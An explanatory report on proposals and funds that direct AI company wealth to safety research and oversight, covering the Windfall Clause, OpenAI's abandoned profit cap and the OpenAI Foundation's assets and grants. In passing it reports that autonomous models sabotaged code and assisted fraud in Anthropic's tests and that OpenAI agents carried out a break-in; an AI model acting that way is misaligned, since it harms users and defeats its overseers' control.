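# Funds built from AI profits to pay for AI safety and oversight

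## What is AI surplus, and why set part of it aside for safety?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best known of those that do little else. Investors now value each at more than a trillion dollars. Since at least 2019, researchers have proposed spending part of the wealth these systems produce on the public good, including on limiting the harm that AI might do. Legislators, donors and the companies themselves have added their own schemes, and a few funds already hold assets.

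Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Oversight means checking and constraining AI developers from outside their management, as boards, auditors, evaluators and regulators do. A safety fund is any pool of money or assets that exists at least partly to pay for either.

AI surplus is what AI systems earn for their owners beyond the full cost of building and running them, or investors' estimate of such future earnings, as reflected in a share price. At the end of 2026, the estimate matters far more than the earnings because AI developers have large sales but very little profit.

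### Revenue, profit, share value and computing capacity

Talk of "AI wealth" often runs together four quantities, and a fund can spend only some of them.

Revenue is what customers pay, and profit is what remains after costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. Operating expenses of $17.5 billion left a loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic mainly blamed the price of computing bought on short contracts. It also booked a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches its employees' gifts to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of roughly $1.4 billion, so its charitable commitments were larger than the surplus available to pay for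 them.

The headline losses are much bigger, but they mostly reflect an accounting adjustment. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion is the adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of what it owes the noteholders, and the accounts record a loss even though no cash has left the company. In the first half of the year, operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

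OpenAI is further from a profit. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relayed press accounts of an investor presentation. Reports give three different figures for its 2025 loss. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reported an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, and a net loss of nearly $39 billion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (2026), summarising a Financial Times account, put the loss at $8 billion excluding restructuring charges and other non-cash items.

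Cash flow matters most to anyone hoping to draw money out of OpenAI. In February 2026 the company expected to spend $25 billion more than it took in that year, and to have no year of positive cash flow before 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. By December it expected a shortfall of $45 billion for 2026 and another $40 billion for 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). These figures are less trustworthy than Anthropic's because they come from leaks and unnamed sources, while Anthropic's come from a prospectus filed with the American securities regulator.

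Share value, by contrast, is what buyers will pay today for a claim on all later profits. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. At that day's close the company was worth about $1.3 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or $1.8 trillion counting those that employees and others may still claim, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The larger figure is about 26 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. It is also uncertain. In early October, prospective buyers had thought up to $2 trillion fair; sometime after 5 November they were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, and some considered $1.1 trillion. On paper, a fund with 1 percent of the company would have lost $7 billion or more in little over a month, with no change in anything Anthropic had sold. OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion in November,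 which was less than it had first sought, as CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* noted.

Computing capacity means the processors and electricity that train and run the models. It is OpenAI's biggest cost by far, and the company's needs grew from 200 megawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026*. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. Revenue goes to these commitments before any safety fund. However, even in a year with no profit to share, a developer can lend machine time to safety researchers, though it gives up whatever else it would have done with the machines.

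Most of the AI surplus is therefore expected profit that founders, employees, investors and one large foundation hold as shares. A fund with a claim on current profits would collect almost nothing from either company. One that owns shares may be worth a lot on paper, but it has to sell some or borrow against them before it can pay researchers.

### Why companies may spend too little on safety

The usual argument for a dedicated fund starts from the idea that safety research is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs *c* to develop and reduces expected harm across the world by *B*. The company that develops it receives only a fraction *s* of that benefit, through fewer accidents of its own and more trust from customers. The company therefore gains only when *s* × *B* is greater than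 *c*, although the world gains whenever *B* is greater than *c*. For example, suppose the method costs $1 billion, prevents $10 billion of harm and returns 5 percent of that to its developer. The developer would spend $1 billion to gain $500 million, so it does not develop the method, and the world misses out on a net benefit of $9 billion.

Competition makes this worse. Careful testing takes time, and a company that holds a model back may lose customers to a rival that does not. If that loss is *d*, the company now needs *s* × *B* to exceed *c* + *d*, and its competitors gain much of *d*.

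Developers have more or less described this trap themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September 2026 essay that an extra year or two spent on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He was appealing to the whole industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, and as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. This is one commentator's reading of a long legal document, but it fits the argument well.

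On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei wrote that the company would keep investing in safety research and would take as long as necessary over training and deployment, whatever the business pressure, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise may be sincere, but Anthropic has nearly $900 billion of commitments that only large and growing sales can cover.

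The underfunding also probably varies by type of work. Customers will pay for a model that does not delete their files, so developers have their own reasons to work on reliability. They also do some unflattering research. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that autonomous models sabotaged code and assisted fraud in Anthropic's controlled tests. The gap should be widest for work that helps rivals as much as the company paying for it, and for outside audits that might embarrass that company. The argument does not quantify the gap, but it does imply that a fund can only do so much. Grants can cover *c* but cannot change *d*, because removing the penalty for delay requires an agreement or rule that binds all the competitors.

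### The case for ordinary taxation, liability or regulation

Critics of special funds propose the simpler option of taxing the companies and letting elected governments decide how to spend the money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which proposes that AI companies make a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, concedes that taxation might be better overall. But it argues that persuading individual firms is easier than winning political majorities for dramatic tax reform, and that a private fund can spend across borders while most tax revenue is spent domestically.

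A tax on profits collects little from a company that makes an operating loss, so it would bring in money about as late as a profit pledge. But a government can pay for a safety institute out of general revenue this year, without waiting for AI profits, and the institute's budget would then not depend on the share price of the companies it examines. This seems to be the critics' strongest point, and the reply that politics is slow does not fully answer it.

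Liability affects *s*. A company that had to pay for all the harm its systems caused would have reason to prevent it even without a grant. Plaintiffs are already trying to hold developers liable. OpenAI faces suits that allege wrongful death and psychological manipulation, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, and a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers over models that it says could cause catastrophic harm. But courts mostly act after the damage is done, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

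Regulation deals with *d* in a way that no grant can, because a testing requirement that applies to every developer leaves no rival free to skip the test. But regulators still need expert staff and testing methods that work, and someone has to pay for both. The alternatives therefore weaken the case for a fund that replaces law, but leave much of the case for a fund that pays for research and independent expertise.

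### Paying for safety and paying citizens

Many proposals to share AI wealth would pay cash to the public, either to compensate people for lost jobs or to spread the gains, and are unrelated to safety research. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require companies to hand over shares, which would fund direct payments to the public, as IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reported.

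Safety work needs far less money than public dividends do. A billion dollars divided among roughly 340 million Americans comes to about $3 each. The same billion would pay for 27 grants the size of the $36 million one that supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). A safety fund can therefore be much smaller than a dividend fund and still change its field. For the same reason, a dividend fund could give safety a share of its income so small that recipients would hardly notice, or its managers could overlook safety entirely.

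Existing and proposed funds do not clearly separate safety work from other social spending, so a fund's size reveals little about how much safety work it will pay for. The OpenAI Foundation planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026 to life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", a heading that includes biological threats and the protection of young users, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). O'Keefe and colleagues list four motives for their pledge (employment, inequality, social stability and better norms among developers), none of which is safety research.

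### Six ways to raise the money

| Route | Who gives | Who controls the money | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit pledge | An AI company, under a contract it signs in advance | A distributor that the contract names | After profits pass a set threshold |
| Foundation shareholding | An AI company, by giving a nonprofit part of its shares | The nonprofit's board | When the nonprofit sells shares or receives dividends |
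| Private gifts | Founders, employees and investors | The donors and the grantmakers they choose | Mostly once owners can sell their shares |
| Computing power | An AI company or a cloud provider | Usually the giver, unless it hands over allocation | At once, as machine time |
| Public ownership | Companies or their shareholders, by law or by sale | A government or a public commission | After a law or a deal, and then as shares pay out |
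| Levy | Companies, according to their AI revenue, computing or electricity use | The legislature and the agency it funds | Soon after the law takes effect, with or without profits |

Three of the six routes (foundation shareholding, private gifts and public ownership) depend on share prices. For example, Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have pledged 80 percent of their holdings to charity, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* noted. At the offer price, the pledge is worth close to $120 billion, but it is to charity in general, with no stated portion for safety. A levy raises cash regardless of the stock market, but it needs a legislature willing to pass it.

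Whatever the route, the money may go into an endowment, a pool of assets kept invested to pay for a purpose over many years. The payout rate is the share of those assets that the fund spends in a year, so spending $5 billion from a $100 billion endowment is a payout rate of 5 percent. The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its payout rate was therefore about 0.025 percent, although it had received its fixed shareholding only in October.

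A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to manage something in the interest of someone else or of a stated purpose. Company directors owe this duty to their corporation, and charity directors owe it to the charity's mission. The duty allows some corporate giving. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that American courts defer to management's judgment and have upheld corporate gifts whose benefit to the company was intangible or uncertain.

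Both OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The board decides how much weight that purpose gets, so it can spend money on safety but doesn't have to spend any particular amount. An earmark would require that spending, because it is a legal rule that reserves money for one purpose. Without an earmark, a board or a legislature can raise money in the name of AI safety and later spend it on something more popular. The drawback is that earmarked money can't be moved if it is later needed more elsewhere.

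## Can AI companies bind themselves in advance to share extreme profits?

A company that makes little or no profit can promise to give away part of an enormous future profit at almost no cost today. The Windfall Clause is a proposal based on this fact. O'Keefe and colleagues published the full version in 2020. It describes a contract between an AI company and a separate body, the distributor. If the company's profits ever become large relative to the world economy, it must pay a rising share of them to the distributor, which spends the money for the general good. OpenAI helped fund the report, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI address for correspondence, so the idea came partly from within the AI industry.

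### How much a company would owe

The payment depends on a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A fixed dollar threshold could become outdated, because advanced AI might grow the economy so much that a profit that seems enormous today becomes ordinary.

The rates work like income tax brackets, so each applies only to the profit within its bracket. The table applies O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative rates to a company whose profit equals 2 percent of world product, with world product assumed to be a round $120 trillion.

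| Profit as a share of world product | Rate on that slice | This company's profit in the slice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $2,400 billion | $250.8 billion |

The company would give away about 10.5 percent of its profit. AI developers are far from the $120 billion profit at which payments begin. Anthropic's entire revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is about $68 billion a year, so it would owe nothing even if it had no costs. When the report came out, Saudi Aramco was the only company that earned enough to owe anything, and the report found no company in history whose profits had passed 1 percent of world product.

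O'Keefe and colleagues list six properties that a good formula for calculating what a company owes should have. Outsiders should be able to check the amount easily. It should scale with the size of the world economy, and it should be large enough to make a difference to the unemployment and inequality that AI may cause. Companies should owe small sums well before they reach windfall profits, partly because a company that has already paid for some years will struggle to convince a court that it never meant to be bound. Earning more should always leave a company better off. Signing the agreement should not put a company at a severe disadvantage to rivals that have not signed.

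The brackets meet most of these fairly well. It is less clear that they meet the last, since investors may prefer a rival that has made no such promise. The report's best answer is to let a company pay in shares instead of cash. The company could then sell new investors a class of shares with a claim on the windfall ahead of the distributor's.

### Who would hand out the money

The body that distributes the money has to spend it well, resist capture, seem legitimate to the people it serves and be acceptable to the companies that sign. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that these aims conflict, and they only sketch three possible designs. In the first, a panel of experts from different countries makes grants to whatever most improves human welfare, and more than one expert must approve each grant. The second is a trust that has every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third is a fund that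 pays specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, under a board that might include governments, AI companies and elected representatives.

None of the sketches reserves anything for safety research. An expert panel could choose to fund it, but a trust that pays everyone equally would have little reason to.

### Why directors may sign

A promise to give away a fifth of a company's profits above some level looks like a breach of its directors' fiduciary duty. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, expect corporate gifts to be reasonable, and they use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate giving, 10 percent of taxable income, as a rough guide. The payment in the table is already about that large, and a bigger windfall would push it well above 10 percent.

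O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005, when investors valued Facebook at about $100 million, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That is absurd pay for running a small company in hindsight, but the decision was defensible at the time.

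They also estimate the cost of signing. Suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, and would then owe $488 billion every year. The promise would have had an expected cost of $649 million, discounted at 10 percent a year, which is about 60 percent more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

This argument weakens as the windfall comes closer. If the same payments began in 10 years instead of 41, with a probability of 10 percent, the same method would give an expected cost of about $170 billion, which no board could pass off as ordinary philanthropy. The report warns that companies will become less willing to sign as their prospects improve. Given the present valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, much of the period when a commitment would have been cheap has probably passed. However, both are public benefit corporations,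 which probably gives their directors more room to make such a promise than they would have at an ordinary company.

Shareholders would find the promise hard to undo once the company has signed it. Delaware courts generally give them about three years from the signing, not from each payment, to challenge a breach of directors' duties. The courts are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of a recipient that has done nothing wrong.

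### How a company could escape

The company itself is the bigger threat, because any loophole could save it hundreds of billions of dollars a year. O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to the crude ways of avoiding payment. A company might book its profits in a subsidiary or a sister company, so the contract should bind the parent and count the whole group's profits. It might pay everything out to shareholders first, but the law allows dividends only from what remains after a company's debts, and a binding clause creates a debt. It might sell its best AI systems to a company that has not signed, but the sale price would count as profit.

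Spending the profits is harder to prevent because it can be legitimate. A developer in a race has good reason to put all its revenue into computing and staff, as Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments suggest, and it could dominate its industry for years without reporting a windfall. The report proposes making the total owed rise smoothly, so that a company gains little by keeping its profits just below a threshold. That may discourage wasteful spending, but it wouldn't affect sincere reinvestment. The report also considers tying payments to a company's market value, which managers can't easily lower without angering shareholders, though the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

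A company could also restructure or ask for new terms, and the contract protects the public only while the distributor enforces it. The report suggests giving the distributor an ownership stake, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and even giving the distributor any AI that would help the company in court. Because a distributor may still not want to enforce the contract, the report also borrows an idea from a law review article by Geoffrey Manne, in which a charity's charter gives an outside party the right to monitor and sue the charity's managers. The report proposes this for the expert grant panel, though it would suit any distributor.

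### Would a clause slow a race?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) argues that besides raising money, the clause could make companies more careful, regardless of how the money is spent. The paper starts from a 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In that model, several companies compete to build an AI system that would transform society. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much a company minds a rival's victory. If *e* is 0, the company doesn't mind, and if *e* is 1, a rival's victory is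 as bad for it as the disaster.

If the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Suppose all the companies have signed, and the winner must donate a share *t* of the prize. The companies value the donation less than winning. Let *f* be how much they mind the money going to the chosen causes, on the same scale as *e*. The effective enmity is then *e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* × *f*). If *t* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.3, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.29, and the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.68. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.41. Both gain because a smaller prize is worth more when it is more likely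 to survive. Ordinary grants can't reduce a company's penalty for delay, but in this model a clause does, by making losing less bad for the company.

Bova and colleagues report three findings:

- Companies often gain by joining, even under a very strong clause. With two companies and middling danger, it pays them to pledge the entire prize as long as *f* is no more than about 0.4.
- They have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, because there are more rivals, smaller gaps between them or greater enmity.
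- They rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead, although the leader would like weaker terms.

The size of the pledge matters a great deal. The company in the table gives away 10.5 percent of its profit, and using that share in the example above raises the winner's safety only from 0.40 to 0.43. The clause that makes companies safe in the model is far harsher than the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched.

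The third finding also has an exception. A leader whose lead is at least *e* will choose full safety anyway, so the clause only costs it money. With the paper's middling settings, and capabilities spread evenly as the model assumes, the leader is that far ahead in about 56 percent of races. If such a company withdrew from the clause, the race would not become more dangerous, but any fund counting on the donation would lose it.

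The model also depends on strong assumptions. There is one winner, a disaster hurts all the companies equally, and no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster. The clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so a single refusal releases everyone. The winner is also assumed to pay what it owes, although it may by then be powerful enough to ignore a court. Bova and colleagues expect companies to look for credible ways to commit because they have so much to gain, but the companies would still need a means of enforcement.

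An essay online by March 2023, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that such a clause could instead intensify the race between AI companies. A chief executive normally controls a small part of a company's profits and answers to shareholders for the rest. Under a clause, up to half of the profit at the highest levels would go to good causes, which management might in practice choose. Many technology executives have strong political views, so they could value a philanthropic fortune nearly as much as a personal one. Each would then have more to gain from winning the race and more to fear from a rival winning it.

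This in effect challenges the model's assumption that all companies feel the same about the donated money. If the winner values that money as highly as its own profit, and the losers dislike it exactly as much as they dislike the winner's profit, the clause changes nothing. If the losers dislike it more, because it pays for a rival's politics, effective enmity rises and the winner takes more risks.

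A commenter on the essay pointed out that the sketches by O'Keefe and colleagues place the money in bodies that the company does not control. The essay's author replied that management would still have a lot of influence over how a company set up such a body. The essay's remedy is for all the companies to name the same beneficiaries in advance. That seems right, and it makes control of the body that distributes the money as important for safety as the rates.

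### OpenAI's profit cap

The closest thing to a real test of such a promise began in March 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and anything beyond it would belong to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. The company negotiated each limit separately and expected to set lower ones in later funding rounds.

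Under this arrangement, the nonprofit's claim began only when investors had received their full return, which could take a very long time, whereas the trigger for a Windfall Clause depends on the size of the world economy. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which was not in the first round (Fortune, 2019), had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion.

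The limit may also have begun to loosen before it disappeared. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites 2023 press reports which claimed that the limit would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. The post adds that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would double in about four years.

OpenAI (2025) said in May that it would replace the cap with ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Fast Company (2025) reported that investors had made dropping the cap a condition of OpenAI's last two funding rounds, and that the Japanese investor SoftBank required a new structure by the end of the year.

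OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, and the nonprofit received a fixed shareholding in place of its claim on the excess. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's said he would not oppose the plan in court, according to Fortune (2025).

The cap would matter by now. OpenAI is valued at $1.25 trillion, so anyone who invested at a valuation below $12.5 billion has passed a hundredfold gain on paper, ignoring dilution from later share issues. Because it needed capital, OpenAI dropped the promise before making the profits it covered. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried about this kind of pressure when they asked that signing not handicap a company against its rivals.

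The promise was also weak as written. OpenAI had said in 2019 that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and the nonprofit that would receive the excess profits also controlled the company. No independent distributor held a contract that it could refuse to give up. The attorneys general could have objected as supervisors of a charity, but OpenAI did not owe them the money. OpenAI never tried using an outside distributor, so this failure does not show whether one would have resisted the same investors.

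### The Windfall Trust and the missing signatures

The nonprofit Windfall Trust has taken up the idea of a body that could receive the money. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, describes a fund owned by all of humanity, in which everyone born would hold a share. Companies would pay in once their profits crossed a threshold, such as 1 percent of the world's economic output. The trust would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and increase the amount over time, according to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a summary of a talk by Anna Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers.

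Windfall Trust now directs much of its work at governments. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a guide to policies for large economic disruption, with tools for assessing risks and scenarios planned for later. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system that would share AI wealth if work stops providing most people's income. These plans are meant to support people who might lose their livelihoods to AI, and their stated aims do not include safety research.

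There is no public sign that any AI company has signed a Windfall Clause. The 2023 essay on race dynamics says its author knew of no company that had signed one and set up a legally binding trust to go with it. About five years after the original report, Jason, a product manager proposing a variant that could start at once, wrote that the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf". Neither writer surveyed companies, and a private agreement is possible, but secrecy would defeat much of the purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to sign for the goodwill of customers, staff and governments, which a secret promise would not earn.

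### What safety research would receive, and when

A signed clause would not guarantee any money for safety research. Even a tiny earmark would change the field, because 1 percent of the payment in the table is $2.5 billion a year, enough for about 70 grants the size of the one that supports Redwood Research. But a company can earn 2 percent of world product only after its AI has spread through much of the economy. Researchers need to find out whether such systems behave as intended before companies build and sell them, and the payments may begin years after the most dangerous decisions.

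A worse problem than delay is that unsafe AI could cause a catastrophe before the profits arrive, which might leave nothing to share. The clause would therefore pay out mainly if AI development had already gone well. The money would still be useful, since someone has to monitor powerful systems after their release, but it would come too late to pay for the work needed to reach those profits safely.

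The small early payments in the formula do not solve this, because they begin only at $120 billion of annual profit. A lower threshold would help a little. Giving shares at signing would help more, since the recipient could sell some long before any windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider payment in shares, but in their version the distributor still waits for extreme profits or an extreme market value. Giving shares at signing would cost a company far more, however, and the clause is attractive mainly because signing it costs almost nothing.

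## What does the OpenAI Foundation own, and what has it paid for?

OpenAI gave shares to its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, so the nonprofit did not have to wait for extreme profits. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of that year, it was the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets because it had gained a new legal claim on OpenAI's value.

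### What the nonprofit gave up and what it got

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. When it set up its capped-profit company, the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions. Its main asset was its claim on profits above the investors' caps.

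In the October 2025 recapitalization, the OpenAI Foundation exchanged its earlier claim on OpenAI for a 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation's board stayed in charge of the business.

Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Let *K* be the most that investors and employees could have received under their caps, and *V* the total that OpenAI pays to all its owners. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *K*, or nothing if *V* was below *K*. With 26 percent of the shares, it receives 0.26 × *V*, which is more than under the old arrangement only if *V* is less than about 1.35 times *K*.

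Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $200 billion under its old claim or $312 billion from its shares. If OpenAI paid out $3 trillion, it would get $2 trillion under the old claim but only $780 billion from the shares. This calculation leaves out later dilution and the Foundation's rights to further shares, and the real total of the caps is hard to estimate. Still, the Foundation clearly gave up most of the gain from an enormous success in return for a share of more modest ones. That may be the better deal for a fund that wants to pay for safety research early.

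### The December 2026 filing

The OpenAI Foundation held $167 billion in assets on 31 December 2025, of which about $140.2 billion was equity in OpenAI and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, EconoTimes reported. The Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times covered on 1 December 2026, showed that it had more assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

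IT之家 describes the rights as warrants, which entitle their holder to obtain shares later on terms agreed in advance. When OpenAI announced the recapitalization, it said the Foundation would receive significant additional shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. The 26 percent stake implied that OpenAI was worth $500 billion at the time. If that is the starting point, OpenAI would have to be worth at least $5 trillion, and the Foundation could not collect before 2040. About 16 percent of the Foundation's reported assets is therefore an estimate of what a distant and uncertain payment is worth today, and is of little use for making grants now.

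The other $140.2 billion is also an estimate, and it is out of date. OpenAI has since sold many new shares at much higher prices, which reduced the Foundation's percentage but raised the value of its stake. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) gives enough figures for a rough calculation. OpenAI was worth $730 billion before its early 2026 fundraising and $852 billion after it raised $122 billion. If the Foundation held 26 percent before that round and bought no new shares, it would have held about 22.3 percent afterward. The $11 billion raised in November would reduce that to roughly 22 percent, worth about $275 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

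*La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026), in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, reports that OpenAI describes the stake as about a quarter of the company. But the article's own total fits the lower figure better. It puts the giving planned by OpenAI's foundation, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX at almost $300 billion, including up to $100 billion from Anthropic and about $11 billion from Musk. Subtracting those amounts leaves at most about $189 billion for the Foundation, or 22 percent of OpenAI's March valuation.

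None of this gain is cash. The November investors paid OpenAI, not the Foundation, and the company has delayed its stock market listing, so the Foundation cannot sell shares on an exchange. The filing covers only 2025, so it does not show whether the Foundation has sold any privately since. Nearly all the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI. According to EconoTimes, the company's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion in the two months to the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections.

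### Pledged, approved and paid

The sums that the OpenAI Foundation has announced are at different stages. The largest is the $25 billion it promised in October 2025 for curing diseases and for AI resilience, its term for helping society cope with the risks of AI. The Foundation calls this an "initial" commitment on its website, so more may follow, but the promise has no deadline and does not oblige it to spend anything in a particular year.

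In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it would spend the pledged sum of at least $1 billion within a year. That sum includes the first spending toward the $25 billion, so the two overlap, but it also covers jobs and community programmes, which are outside the larger pledge.

By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家. The site does not explain where these totals come from, and they can't be from a filing that covers 2025. If they are right, the Foundation approved its $1 billion about four months early but has not yet paid it all out. This is normal, because funders often pay large grants in instalments. But researchers can hire people only with money they have or can count on, so the payment schedule matters to them as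 much as the total approved.

The nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. Its 2026 approvals are about 24 times the 2025 total and equal about 0.6 percent of the assets in the filing.

### What the money is for

The programmes that the Foundation announced between spring and October 2026 add up to about $665 million.

| Programme | Amount | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Economic Futures | $250 million | Studying and responding to AI's effects on work and the economy |
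| AI Resilience | More than $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
| Public Data for Health | More than $125 million | Open scientific datasets |
| AI for Alzheimer's | $100 million | Disease research, biomarkers, treatments |
| People-First AI Fund | $59.5 million | Community groups, arts and local news |

The two health programmes come to $225 million, about a third of the total. One recipient, OpenADMET, will build open datasets and contests to test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs a drug. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) justifies such grants on the grounds that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive to pay for them. This is also the public-good argument for funding safety research.

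The People-First AI Fund began with $50 million for American nonprofits. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million went to 208 groups in December 2025 and the other $9.5 million followed in 2026. A second round gave $50 million to 163 groups, including a legal aid office in California and a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI or none. This makes the fund hard to dismiss as a way of winning customers for ChatGPT, but it has little to do with safety research.

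If the $1 billion in approvals includes all of these programmes, about $335 million went to other grants. Some of that may be for AI resilience, so the table's figure for each programme is a minimum.

### How much reaches safety research

In 2024, when the nonprofit was tiny, at least a quarter of its grants went to AI safety. Observer lists $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded, and $950,000 for the University of California, Berkeley, to study superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people. In 2025, when the Foundation became rich, the total grew more than fivefold, but the December grants to community groups made up all but about $500,000 of it. Spending on safety research therefore almost certainly fell that year.

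The 2026 figure is higher but uncertain. On 1 June, Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. He named four areas of work but did not say how much each would receive.

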